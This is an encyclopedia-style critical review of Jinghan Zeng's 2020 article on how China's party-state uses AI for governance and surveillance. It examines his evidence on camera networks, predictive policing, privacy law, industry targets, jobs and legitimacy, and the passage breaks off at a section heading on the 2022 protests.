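# Jinghan Zeng's "Artificial intelligence and China's authoritarian governance" (2020)

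## The article and the debate it entered

*Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* is a journal article by the political scientist Jinghan Zeng. It is about how China's party-state, in which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) directs the organs of the state, uses artificial intelligence to govern, and whether AI will help the Party stay in power. *International Affairs*, the journal of the London policy institute Chatham House, published it online on 13 October 2020 and in print that November (volume 96, issue 6, pages 1441–1459). Quotations below follow Zeng's accepted manuscript, held in Lancaster University's repository, which predates copy-editing. The differences from the published version appear small, and in the abstract they are a comma, an added "to" and a lower-case "western".

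Zeng was Professor of China and International Studies at Lancaster at the time, his title in the Chatham House interview *Can China become the AI superpower?* (Horton and Zeng, 2021). He previously lectured at Royal Holloway, University of London, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' profile *Jinghan Zeng*. He has since left Lancaster and is now professor and head of the Department of Public and International Affairs at City University of Hong Kong, according to the university's *Academic & Teaching Staff* page.

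Zeng argues that AI belongs to a package of digital tools that the party-state has adopted both to improve public services and to tighten its control. In his view, China can move faster than Western democracies because it has a huge internet market, a strong state and a public with "weak civil awareness", so privacy concerns constrain developers less. Whether the CCP survives depends on how AI affects its legitimacy, meaning the public's acceptance of its right to rule, and better surveillance alone does not determine the outcome. Zeng traces this legitimacy to economic growth, social stability and ideology. AI could help or hurt the Party in each of these areas, and he describes China's approach as a gamble.

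### Liberating and repressive technology

In the early 2010s, many scholars and journalists thought the internet would be very bad for dictators. Zeng calls this the "liberating technology" view, and it rests on two mechanisms. The first is the free flow of information. A government that controls newspapers and television can hide a beating or a stolen election, but this is harder once people can tell each other about it online. The second is collective mobilization. People who are angry but isolated can use the internet to find out how many others are angry too, and to agree on a place and time to protest.

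The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia at the end of 2010, seemed to confirm this. Zeng recalls the labels "Facebook Revolution" for Egypt, "YouTube Uprising" for Syria and "Twitter Uprising" for Iran. The Iranian example does not belong with the others, because Iran is not an Arab country and its "Twitter" protests took place in 2009. Some writers expected a fourth wave of democratization. Then most of the transitions failed, and scholars began to treat digital technology as a tool whose effects depend on who uses it and where.

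The later "repressive technology" view holds that authoritarian governments learned to use the same tools, and that some became stronger. They could block information, flood the network with their own, and spread falsehoods. Zeng cites two studies of Chinese censorship by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that censors allowed a fair amount of criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together. This matters for the older view because it suggests that a government can tolerate some free flow of information and still suppress mobilization.

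By the time Zeng wrote, writing about China usually took the repressive view. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, is a typical example. It describes jail terms for spreading online "rumors", crackdowns on unauthorized VPNs (services that let users get around internet controls), and video surveillance with facial recognition as parts of one growing apparatus under President Xi Jinping.

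Zeng mostly agrees with this account of what the state can do, and he treats China as the most successful case of a government mastering digital technology. He disagrees about what follows. Both views describe a contest between state and society over communication, but Zeng denies that the outcome of that contest determines whether the regime survives. Surveillance "alone – no matter how powerful it is – cannot guarantee the continuation of the CCP", because a government can win the contest over information and still lose public support if jobs disappear.

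### The 2016 article and its missing warning

Zeng had written about this question before. In 2016 China's legislature adopted a five-year plan with the goal to "implement the national big data strategy", according to *China’s Data Ambitions* from the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American research institute. That November, in *China’s date with big data*, Zeng (2016) described a regime moving towards a "Big Brother 2.0" model that combined coercion with cooptation (winning people over or drawing them in so that they have less reason to resist).

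So far this is the repressive view, but Zeng also complained that writers on digital technology looked at the balance of power between state and society and neglected the balance inside regimes. He warned that massive data might change who holds power within the state, and so "backfire" on the rulers who had gathered it. For example (the illustration is not Zeng's), an office that can search everyone's movements and payments can also search those of officials, which gives its chief leverage over colleagues who outrank him. Data that strengthens the state against society can therefore make its leaders less secure against their own subordinates.

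*Disrupting the Chinese state*, a study from the same years of how digital technology was changing government in China, reaches a less worried conclusion. It presents new ways of gathering and processing data as adding to the state's governing capabilities, and finds a growing symbiosis between the Party-state and private internet companies. The two positions are partly compatible, since a tool can make a government more capable and also upset relations among the people who run it. But they lead to different expectations about whether leaders should welcome more data.

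The 2016 article's warning of a backfire does not appear in the 2020 article. Zeng cites the earlier article in six footnotes but does not discuss the warning in any of them. The footnotes support points about censorship and propaganda, the Golden Shield Project (the state's programme of network control, which includes the Great Firewall), the modernization of government, the monitoring of neighbourhoods, and the public's low resistance to surveillance. One lists the 2016 article among works holding that digital technology has strengthened authoritarian rule, which is about half of what it argued.

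In 2020 Zeng is still interested in the internal workings of the state, but he now places the dangers to the regime outside the bureaucracy, in the labour market and public belief. In 2016 he had seen a change in the internal balance of power as a danger. In 2020 the internal problem is that departments do not share their data, and he presents AI as a possible remedy. He gives no reason for the change, and the old warning would still fit. If AI joins up the records of rival departments, somebody ends up in charge of the joined records, and the departments that lost them have a grievance. Zeng notes that departments are less willing to share than many people expected, but he does not ask how they might respond to losing control of their records.

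### The 2017 AI plan, and what counts as AI

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan) in July 2017, between the two articles. Most outsiders now start from this document. Four central agencies had issued a three-year "Internet +" AI plan the year before, but the 2017 AI plan was much more ambitious. It set out three steps towards making China a leading AI power by 2030, with a target for the size of the AI industry at each step. *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a study of the policy debates around the plan, adds that China also aimed to become the driving force in setting ethical norms and standards for AI.

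The extracts Zeng quotes, in English translation, show that the plan's drafters wanted AI to serve both the economy and public order. AI would be a "new engine of economic development", and officials could use it to give early warning of "major situations" and to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". The drafters also asked for a media campaign to make the healthy development of AI "a consensus in all of society". These are statements of intention, even where they use the present tense. No government in 2017 could reliably infer a crowd's psychology from sensor data, so the plan's claim that AI "can" do so is evidence of what officials wanted.

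Zeng uses "AI" as an umbrella term for digital technology able "to perform tasks that would usually require human intelligence". (The definition comes, a little surprisingly, from the *Oxford Dictionary of Phrase and Fable*.) Under the umbrella he puts a classification that he takes from the management scholars Andreas Kaplan and Michael Haenlein:

| Type | What Zeng means by it | Status in 2020, according to Zeng |
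|---|---|---|
| Narrow (weak) AI | Systems for specific tasks, such as Apple's assistant Siri or self-driving cars | All existing AI |
| General (strong) AI | Systems with cognitive abilities at the human level | Not yet achieved |
| Super AI | Systems with self-awareness that surpass people in all areas | Hypothetical |

He adds that narrow AI performs below human level, which confuses the range of tasks a system can do with how well it does them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo could only play Go, but it had beaten the world's best player at a match in China two months before the State Council issued its plan. The scheme is also dated, because the general-purpose language models that appeared after 2020 handle far too many kinds of task to fit well in the same category as Siri, whether or not one wants to call them general AI.

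The classification still matters in the article because different parts of the argument involve different kinds of AI. Everything Zeng reports about government services and policing involves narrow AI. His suggestion that computers might one day make central planning work depends on super AI, and he says plainly that this prospect is remote. A reader could therefore accept everything he says about policing and still reject the planning argument.

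### "Broad and incoherent"

Zeng places China's use of AI within a "broad and incoherent adaptation strategy to governance by digital means". He uses the phrase in the abstract and again in the introduction but never defines it, so readers have to infer its meaning from what he says later. The phrase also seems at odds with the abstract's opening sentence, which calls the same approach "proactive and strategic".

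"Broad" means that AI is one of several tools, along with big data, internet controls and electronic government, that the state uses both to serve people and to watch them. Official language is broad too. Zeng observes that "to develop AI" has become a policy slogan that leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

The term "incoherent" depends on a view of the Chinese state that scholars call fragmented authoritarianism. In this view, power is divided vertically among the centre, provinces, cities, towns and villages, and horizontally among central agencies whose responsibilities sometimes compete. Factions, localities and departments all use these divisions to pursue their own interests, so the centre often gets results it did not want. Outsiders, by contrast, often imagine that Beijing's commands reach the villages unchanged.

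China's AI plan is carried out mainly by companies and local governments, which want profits, investment and regional growth. Zeng judges that the race with the United States, which dominates foreign commentary, is often irrelevant to their daily work. He concludes that China's approach is not "a coherent, national-concerted effort" and that observers should not exaggerate Beijing's capacity to coordinate it. Local officials share a direction and a slogan, but the strategy is incoherent in execution because each of them interprets the slogan to suit local needs.

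This is probably the most useful idea in the article, but it is harder to test than it looks. NBR reports that 31 provincial units had released action or implementation plans for big data by the end of 2018. These governments may have been jumping on a bandwagon for their own reasons, or they may equally have been following an order from the centre. Telling which requires evidence of what happened after the plans came out, such as whether provinces bought systems that work together and whether Beijing could make them change course.

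Researchers who have done fieldwork share some of Zeng's impatience with the usual account of China's technological development. In *Demystifying big data in China*, Chan, Zeng and Pun (Jing Zeng, not Jinghan Zeng) introduce seven articles informed by fieldwork and object to accounts that reduce this development to a monolithic, state-led master plan. Their emphasis differs from his because they want to draw attention to labour and friction as well as power.

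Jinghan Zeng's wording sometimes conflicts with his own thesis. Throughout the article, he describes "China" as embracing AI, making bold moves and taking gambles, as if it were a single actor. Some of this is just the shorthand of international relations. But calling something a gamble implies that someone chose to take the risk, and if provinces and firms are each deciding what risks to take, it is less clear that anyone in Beijing chose the overall risk.

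### The evidence

Zeng says that he draws on "both open source material and fieldwork in China". The manuscript's 89 footnotes cite the open sources, but none cites an interview or a site visit, and Zeng does not say where he went or whom he met. Conversations in China may have shaped his judgement, and he may have left the speakers out to protect them, which would be understandable given the subject, but readers cannot check what he was told.

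Most of the article's examples of AI in use come from the press, much of it Chinese and state-run, such as the news agency Xinhua and *China Daily*. Such reports are decent evidence that an office launched a system and of what it hoped to gain, but weak evidence that the system works. Zeng writes, citing *China Daily*, that facial recognition has helped thousands of families find lost children, and he takes from another Chinese newspaper a figure of 99.9% accuracy at 100,000 comparisons a second. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of accuracy was measured and on which photographs. If it means one error per thousand comparisons, the system makes a hundred errors a second. Several pages later, Zeng offers the same story of the lost children as an example of how state media shape public opinion of AI. He is right about that, and he should have treated the story more cautiously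 when he first used it.

The case for fragmentation is better supported, because a long line of scholarship backs the general model, but there is less evidence for applying that model to AI. Zeng relies on a single article in the Chinese journal *Socialism Studies*, which he cites four times in a row, for the claims that Chinese departments run surveillance cameras that cannot share footage and that cities have begun to use AI to connect them. He cites his own 2016 article for the public's low resistance to surveillance and his own 2015 book for the sources of the CCP's legitimacy. The 2020 article applies these claims from his earlier work without testing them again.

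Policy documents are the other main source, and they are good evidence of what the central government wanted and how it justified it. They are good evidence of practice only if lower levels of government carry them out faithfully, and Zeng argues that they often don't. The stronger his argument about fragmentation is, the less anyone can learn from the 2017 AI plan about what a police station or a city office does with AI. Finding that out would require procurement records, interviews with the officials who use the systems, and comparisons between places that adopted them and places that did not.

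## How the state uses AI, and why China could move quickly

### Services and policing

Zeng's simplest example is the business licence. In 2017 the industry and commerce bureau in Guangzhou, a large city in southern China, introduced an "AI + Robot" registration system. An applicant files the forms electronically and goes through a face check, the software confirms the applicant's identity, and the system issues a licence. Xinhua carried an official claim that the wait fell from three days to ten minutes. Zeng does not say how many applications the software rejected or sent to a clerk. It is also hard to tell how much of the saving comes from AI. Putting the forms online may account for most of it, since a paper file can spend most of those three days waiting to be processed.

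Zhejiang province has worked with the technology company Alibaba since 2018 on the province's platform for public questions and complaints. The platform uses machine learning to turn provincial and city records into two knowledge bases, one for the whole province and one for local affairs, which it draws on to deal with enquiries. The province also set up a team of "AI trainers" to help the system handle more personal requests. Zeng gives no figures for how well the system works. Hangzhou, the provincial capital, has since added chatbots that answer questions about administrative matters. Weber (2025) writes in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that the authorities hope to deal with complaints before people become angry. Complaints can also show officials where trouble might start.

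The search for abducted children has two steps. Software first uses a childhood photograph to generate a picture of what the child might look like today. A second program then compares that picture with faces in a missing persons database, a task a human analyst would find slow and confusing. The 99.9% accuracy figure covers only this comparison. The generated picture is an estimate, and if it is a poor likeness, even a very accurate comparison will miss the child.

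Zeng's last policing example is crime prediction. Cameras identify people by their faces and the way they walk, and the system records where they go, including places such as hardware stores that sell kitchen knives. It then estimates each person's chance of committing a crime and automatically warns the police about suspicious individuals or groups. Zeng writes that this is making "Minority Report-style policing become a reality", but his evidence is a 2017 press report about a system under development and a vice-minister's remark about what the police could know "if we use our smart systems and smart facilities well".

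Predicting attacks from shopping trips is also statistically difficult, because so few shoppers are planning one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people visit hardware stores and 100 of them are planning a stabbing. A system that flags 99% of the planners and 1% of everyone else would produce 99 correct warnings and 9,999 false ones. The police would have to question about a hundred shoppers to find one attacker, and a real system would probably be less accurate.

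Police in Xinjiang were already using something close to the system Zeng describes. The state has detained and monitored Uyghurs and other Muslims on a very large scale in this western region. Zeng mentions the region in a single sentence, about American sanctions on companies that helped with surveillance there. Liyanage (2024), in *Tyranny of City Brain*, recounts how the advocacy group Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that Xinjiang's police used. The app communicates with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools data about the region's residents.

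In its 2019 report on the app, Human Rights Watch found that officers entered details as personal as a person's blood type. The platform flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or not socialising with neighbours, and prompted officers to investigate them. Police sent some of those they investigated to political education camps. This is the best-documented case of predictive policing in China, and it was public more than a year before Zeng's article appeared. Including it would have made his account of AI in policing much darker, because in Xinjiang a false alarm, such as one about a kitchen knife, could lead to detention rather than just an awkward conversation.

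### Many cameras on one street

Zeng applies the idea of fragmented authoritarianism mainly to surveillance cameras. Government departments, public institutions and social organizations have each bought their own. One street may have dozens, many filming the same stretch of pavement, and they often use different video standards and information systems. An officer following a suspect down that street may therefore have to ask several owners for recordings and then find a way to play them. The owners have little reason to help, because each answers to its own superiors and pays for its cameras from its own budget. Zeng finds it ironic that bureaucratic politics holds back the world's largest surveillance network.

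AI is supposed to fix this. Zeng reports that cities have run pilot projects to join thousands of cameras into one network, but he does not explain what the AI does. Draft rules from the Minhang District government (2025) in Shanghai give a better idea. They define "structured" video data as what remains after software has picked out the people and vehicles in the footage and turned their features and movements into text or graphics. Once every camera's footage has been turned into lines such as "man, green coat, north gate, 9.14 a.m.", a computer can search all of them together, whatever the make of camera. Software can therefore help with incompatible formats, but it can do little about a department that does not want to share. Somebody still has to connect the cameras to a common network, and their owners have to agree to this or be ordered to do it.

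Zeng writes that at least 30 million cameras and 4,000 police officers have watched Beijing's streets since 2015, but the camera figure is almost certainly wrong. It would mean more than one camera for each of the city's roughly 22 million people. It is also larger than the total for Skynet, the national camera project that includes Beijing's network. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* puts that total at 20 million cameras across 16 provinces and cities.

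Reports from the time give far smaller figures. Business Standard's *Beijing has over 30,000 surveillance cameras* (2015) takes its number from a state-owned news agency. Quartz's *Absolutely everywhere in Beijing is now covered by police video surveillance* reports that a few months later the police put the total at over 46,000, with more than 4,300 officers to monitor the footage. That is about eleven cameras per officer, whereas Zeng's figures imply 7,500. The 30 million figure is probably a mistake for 30,000.

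Later estimates for Beijing are higher, but they vary widely. A 2019 ranking by the consumer website Comparitech, which Zeng cites for another claim, gave the city about 40 cameras per 1,000 people, as South China Morning Post's *Big brother is watching you* shows. That comes to roughly 800,000 cameras. Comparitech now says 11.2 million, a figure it calculated from an estimate of 700 million cameras in all of China by assuming that every city has the same number per person.

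### How far integration has come

Police forces began to combine their own records before the 2017 AI plan. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe "synthetic operations centers", the first of which opened in Hangzhou in 2013 with Alibaba's help. These centres bring together files from the cybersecurity, criminal and economic crime units, Skynet footage and data on internet users. Jiayuguan, a city in the north-western province of Gansu, reportedly assembled about 300 million pieces of data this way between 2017 and 2019 and solved more than 460 cases of fraud and theft, but made only thirty-odd arrests. The units involved all belong to the same police bureau, which can order them to cooperate, so sharing data is easier for them than for a school, a transport authority and a police station.

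The central government had planned to link public cameras across the country by 2020. In 2025, Weber reported in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* that systems still did not always work together, because cities and provinces had bought them from different companies. Even within one city, the police often use software that is incompatible with other services' software. Hundreds of cities have a "city brain", a platform that combines data from sources such as traffic cameras, energy meters and city records, but Weber reports that these platforms often have not extended beyond the city limits.

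Work on sharing data has nevertheless extended across provincial borders. It began with Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, which have about 109 million people between them, and has spread to Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, with 174 million. Weber concludes that the Party can now monitor more than a fifth of China's population "via a single pair of screens". This seems too strong, given his account of incompatible software in the same article. Information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials before it reaches Beijing.

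Recent regulations suggest that the problem Zeng described persists. The State Council's *公共安全视频图像信息系统管理条例* (2025), a national regulation on public security cameras, requires local governments to plan together, use existing systems and avoid duplicate construction. These requirements would have little point if duplication had ended. The government first published draft rules in 2016, but progress then stalled for years, according to Sixth Tone. The final version requires operators of public camera systems to tell the police each system's location, the number and type of its devices, and how long it keeps footage. The Beijing Public Security Bureau gave operators of existing systems until 1 July 2025 to register. Registration gives the police a useful inventory of cameras but does not combine their footage into a single feed.

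Local rules go further. In late 2024 the Putuo District government (2024), also in Shanghai, set a goal of full coverage and network-wide sharing for the cameras it pays for, with unified standards and a coordinating working group. Minhang's draft rules of December 2025 describe a district "sensing center" for pooling government video, and mention video systems that telecom operators and individual units have built for themselves. Shanghai is one of the richest and best-run cities in China, yet two of its districts were still writing rules to bring their own cameras together. Zeng's diagnosis therefore still holds, but AI looks less convincing as a remedy, because much of the work consists of common standards, budgets and orders from above, which AI can't replace.

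The leadership also may not want complete integration. Weber discusses the political scientist Minxin Pei's argument that the party-state deliberately keeps several rival security agencies, so that leaders have more than one source of information and no single agency becomes too powerful. On this view, some of the fragmentation that Zeng treats as a defect protects the leaders. Weber thinks AI could let them keep this protection and still get information directly, because camera data can reach Beijing without local officials editing it. That may be true of cameras, but a lot of surveillance data still comes from people. Deng and colleagues describe neighbourhood staff who exaggerate or invent small hazards so they can "solve" them, and who may leave serious protests out of their reports.

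### Data and computing power

Zeng credits China with four advantages in AI: abundant data, a strong state with few legal limits, a public that offers little resistance, and companies that cooperate. The argument about data comes from Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google's business in China. In 2019 China had 854 million internet users, compared with 312 million in the United States, and its users produced an enormous amount of material for training AI. Lee argues that the quantity of data becomes decisive once computing power and engineering talent "reach a certain threshold". Zeng quotes this condition but then treats data as more important than computing power or talent.

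The argument holds up fairly well for facial recognition. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the Chinese companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market in the early 2020s. A government with millions of cameras can supply the kind of data such companies need.

When the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese developers found that they had fallen behind on language models despite China's many internet users. A month earlier, the United States had restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train large models, and many people in China feared for the future of the industry. Singer and Sheehan judge that the restrictions had only a modest effect in the end, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. By early 2025,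 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model at the global frontier. Still, the chip restrictions would not have caused such alarm if data had mattered more than computing power. Lee could fairly reply that language models had raised the threshold, but the data advantage is much less useful if the threshold keeps rising.

China's political system also reduces its data advantage. Some analysts think censorship has held back Chinese language models by limiting the text available for training, although Weber takes DeepSeek's success as a sign that companies are catching up anyway. Zeng's own camera case also weakens his argument, because it is hard to train a model on all the data when separate departments hold them.

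Large collections of data also leak easily. In 2019 a Chinese AI company focused mainly on security leaked 2.56 million user records containing identity numbers, addresses, photographs, workplaces and locations. Zeng correctly noted that such incidents were putting pressure on the government to regulate.

### Whom the privacy laws bind

Zeng wrote that legal resistance to state surveillance programmes in China was "virtually none", and that technology was the main barrier to Chinese AI. Less than a year after his article came out, China had a general privacy law, the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). It applies to companies and state bodies, and has a separate section on state bodies. But Article 13, in China Briefing's English text (2021), lets organizations use personal data without consent to perform statutory duties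 or respond to public health emergencies, among other grounds. The police have a statutory duty to keep order, so they will seldom need anyone's consent. The draft law also let state bodies skip notifying people where doing so might hinder their work, according to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which took effect that June, follow a similar pattern. They cover any organization that decides how to use facial data, which nominally includes police bureaus. A business that checks identities by face has to offer customers another method, and any organization that stores the faces of 100,000 people has to register with the regulator. But the duties to inform people and to keep facial data inside the device don't apply where another law or administrative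 regulation provides otherwise. Facial recognition cameras are allowed in public places if they are necessary for public security. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the rules jointly with the Cyberspace Administration, and the police help enforce them.

The rules also exempt research and the training of algorithms, so developers can keep using faces to train their models, although the privacy law still applies. Much of the advantage that Zeng described therefore remains.

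The 2025 camera regulation puts some limits on officials. They need legal authority to view footage, they may not view more than their duties require, and the operator must record who viewed it and why. If an official breaks these rules, a superior body orders a correction and decides on the punishment, unless the breach amounts to a crime. Weber calls state surveillance "legally unconstrained", which is a little too strong as a description of the text of these laws but closer to the truth about their enforcement, because the people who enforce the limits belong to the same hierarchy as the people who might break them.

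### Public resistance and the health code

The claim that the Chinese public offers little resistance is hard to test because open resistance is dangerous in China. Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, analysed 395 articles on the messaging platform WeChat and 372 posts on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. They found a wide range of worries about AI, and members of the general public wrote roughly two thirds of the Zhihu posts. But the sample came from searches for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", so it consists of people who already thought the ethics of AI worth discussing. Earlier research they cite found little critical debate in social media posts about AI in general. None of this research measures how many people object to state surveillance.

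Public anger has had results when its target was a company. In 2018 a promotional video showed a Megvii system that would monitor pupils' faces and emotions in school, and after an outcry online the Ministry of Education announced that it would regulate such products. A visitor successfully sued a zoo over its use of facial recognition. By late 2020 local opposition to surveillance technology was prompting new privacy legislation, according to Fortune (2020). These cases fit Zeng's observation that Chinese debate about privacy was mostly about companies, but "weak civil awareness" describes them poorly. People who sue a zoo know that they have rights, and they may also know that suing the police would be harder.

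The COVID-19 health code, which Tencent and Alibaba introduced in 2020, was a large test of what people would accept from the state. It used data on a person's movements and contacts to assign them a colour, with green for low or no risk and yellow or red for higher risk. Guards checked the code at the entrances to housing estates, offices and stations and let in only people with green. Zeng reports that nearly a billion people used the app and that it shared data with the security services. He recognises the privacy problem but presents the code mainly as part of a worldwide shift towards surveillance for public health.

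In June 2022 officials in Henan province used the health code against depositors who were planning to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, because they could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks. The depositors' codes turned red, which kept them off trains and out of public buildings, although they posed no known risk of infection. The privacy law had been in force for more than seven months and did not prevent this. A national outcry then led the city's disciplinary authorities to announce that officials had wrongly given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and to punish five of those responsible. Public tolerance of the health code evidently depended on what people thought it was for.

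### Cooperative companies

Zeng's account of business is the most one-sided of the four. He writes that the internet giants give the state "full cooperation". The Party has committees inside most of these companies, and the companies competed for places on a "national AI team" in which the government gave each one a field to lead, such as self-driving cars for Baidu and smart cities for Alibaba. He contrasts this with Apple, which in 2016 openly refused to help the FBI get into an encrypted phone. He overlooks Apple's record in China, which supports his argument. Deng and colleagues point out that in 2018 a state-controlled company in Guizhou province took over the storage of data for Apple's Chinese iCloud users. They add that the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 gave the police a right to user data that companies collect, which makes the cooperation Zeng describes partly compulsory.

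Companies and the state have often clashed on matters other than police requests. Between 2020 and 2022 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. These disputes show that the leadership did not consider the companies obedient enough, but they concerned finance, market power and a foreign listing, and are not evidence that anyone refused to hand data to the police. Companies have also resisted regulation with some success. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have required generative AI developers to guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which is practically impossible. Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied against the draft, scholars criticised it in public, and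 Singer and Sheehan report that the regulator had softened it by July.

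## Whether AI strengthens Communist Party rule

Zeng writes that if policing were all that mattered, the answer to whether AI will strengthen authoritarian rule "seems to be yes". He thinks the Party's legitimacy matters more, so the answer depends on how AI affects growth, stability and ideology, the three sources of that legitimacy. The Party needs a booming AI economy in the short run and an orderly society while AI changes how people work. Proof that communist values are superior would come only in the remote future.

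These aims can conflict. A company that replaces half its clerks with software may raise both output and unemployment, so short-term success could make the transition harder.

### Growth and the industry targets

Zeng calls the economy the most important indicator of whether China's AI plans succeed. Growth has been the Party's main source of legitimacy since the early 1980s, and as it slowed, many leaders came to count on high technology to revive it. The 2017 AI plan therefore set targets for the size of the AI industry: more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1,000 billion by 2030. In a footnote, Zeng doubts that the industry will reach the 2020 target, partly because of the pandemic, but he doesn't give his other reasons.

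He also leaves out the word "core". In the English text, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), these targets apply to AI's "core industry", and related industries have separate targets of 1, 5 and 10 trillion yuan for the same years. Which output counts towards each target therefore depends on where officials draw the line between core and related industries.

They seem to have drawn it in different places. In September 2020, a week before the date on Zeng's manuscript, a vice-minister of industry said that the core industry had reached 51 billion yuan in 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). By that figure, the industry had to triple in a year to meet the target, and Zeng's doubt was reasonable. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, put the industry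 at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1% from the year before (Xinhua, 2021). That implies about 263 billion for 2019, five times the vice-minister's figure and already well above the target. The 2021 report refers to the "AI industry" without the word "core", so CAICT was probably counting more things.

Later figures look very strong. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), an annual report on the industry, puts the core AI industry at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024. The industry minister put it at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the target for 2025 and already above the target for 2030.

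The figures are inconsistent, though. Yan (2024), in *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023*, reported 578.4 billion yuan for the core industry in 2023, whereas CAICT's growth rate for 2024 implies about 730 billion. Either the two counts differ in scope or somebody revised the figures.

TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) attributes 566.5 billion of the roughly 908 billion yuan total for 2024 to applications, where AI phones, computers and connected cars drove growth. An AI assistant is only a small part of a phone, so AI phones arguably belong under related industries. Infrastructure and models make up the other 341 billion or so. These two grew by about 50% in 2024, and another 18% in 2025 would have taken them past 400 billion. China therefore probably met its 2025 target even if applications are excluded, but the claim that it has already met the 2030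 target depends on counting the phones and cars.

The AI industry is also small relative to China's economy. Its 1.2 trillion yuan is equivalent to less than 1% of China's 2025 GDP, which was about 140 trillion yuan. AI could matter much more by making other companies more productive. CAICT describes a home appliance maker that used AI to choose settings for 85 moulding machines and raised their overall effectiveness by 30%, and carmakers that cut the cost of each aerodynamic simulation by 60%. These are success stories chosen by an institute that promotes the industry, and they don't show how much AI has added to national growth or whether people give the Party credit for it.

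### Jobs

AI helps the police keep order, but it could also make order much harder to keep by putting many people out of work. Zeng argues that China's push for AI will speed up these job losses, while more cautious countries may suffer less. Drawing on the Chinese scholar Gao Qiqi, he expects this wave of unemployment to be unusual because it will reach graduates and office workers. Gao argues that governments have long experience of pressure from unemployed workers but very little from unemployed intellectuals, who are harder to "soothe".

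Gao may be right, but mass unemployment doesn't always threaten the Party as much as one might expect. Chinese state companies laid off tens of millions of workers around the turn of the century. There were many protests, but the Party stayed in power, helped by an economy growing fast enough to offer many of those workers other jobs. An AI boom might also create jobs for workers who are laid off, or it might reduce the number of jobs available to them.

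Zeng overstates China's share of the workers affected by automation. Citing the McKinsey Global Institute, he writes that 400 to 800 million people worldwide will have to find new occupations by 2030, and that "most of those people – up to 100 million" will be Chinese. But 100 million is at most a quarter of that total. Zeng seems to have combined two separate estimates from McKinsey's 2017 report, *Jobs lost, jobs gained*. Automation could displace 400 to 800 million people, and a smaller group of 75 to 375 million might have to switch to a different kind of occupation. The 100 million Chinese workers belong to the smaller group. China has the most people affected, as Zeng says, but nowhere near a majority. The 100 million figure is also the upper end of McKinsey's range and assumes that companies adopt automation quickly.

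Chinese officials saw this risk from the start. In the 2017 AI plan, they listed the "transformation of employment structures" (DigiChina's translation) among the technology's possible effects and warned of consequences for social stability. Zeng quotes the plan's more confident passages. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through the economy, and told officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards work that creates jobs. Official unemployment among urban 16- to 24-year-olds who were not students was 18.9% that month. A property slump and weak demand could explain much of this, so the figure is poor evidence that AI is taking jobs, but it does show that the young people Gao worries about were already having trouble finding work.

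### Facial recognition and local unrest

The best evidence that AI helps the state keep order comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues' *AI-tocracy* (2023). They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for police purchases of facial recognition, and compared prefectures, the level of government below the province.

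When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something usually varies), police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases work. Police buy facial recognition where there has been unrest, so simply comparing places that have more of it with places that have less could make it look as if the software caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which the police can't control. Some weather makes unrest more likely, especially on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. If facial recognition works, this weather should lead to less unrest in places that have already bought a lot of the software than in places that have bought little.

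They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects how well cities are run.

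The estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise, and it is significant only at the 10% level in the simplest version of the test. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI isn't random, so a capable police force might both buy more software and handle crowds better. The database also contains only events that reached the news. Beraja and colleagues say that their results do not mean China's stability rests mainly on AI.

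Their findings about companies further complicate Zeng's argument. Two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products, and its likelihood of starting to export had tripled. Zeng separates surveillance from growth and says growth matters more to the Party's survival. But if police contracts help companies build products they can sell elsewhere, surveillance also contributes to growth.

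### The 2022 protests and the problem of errors

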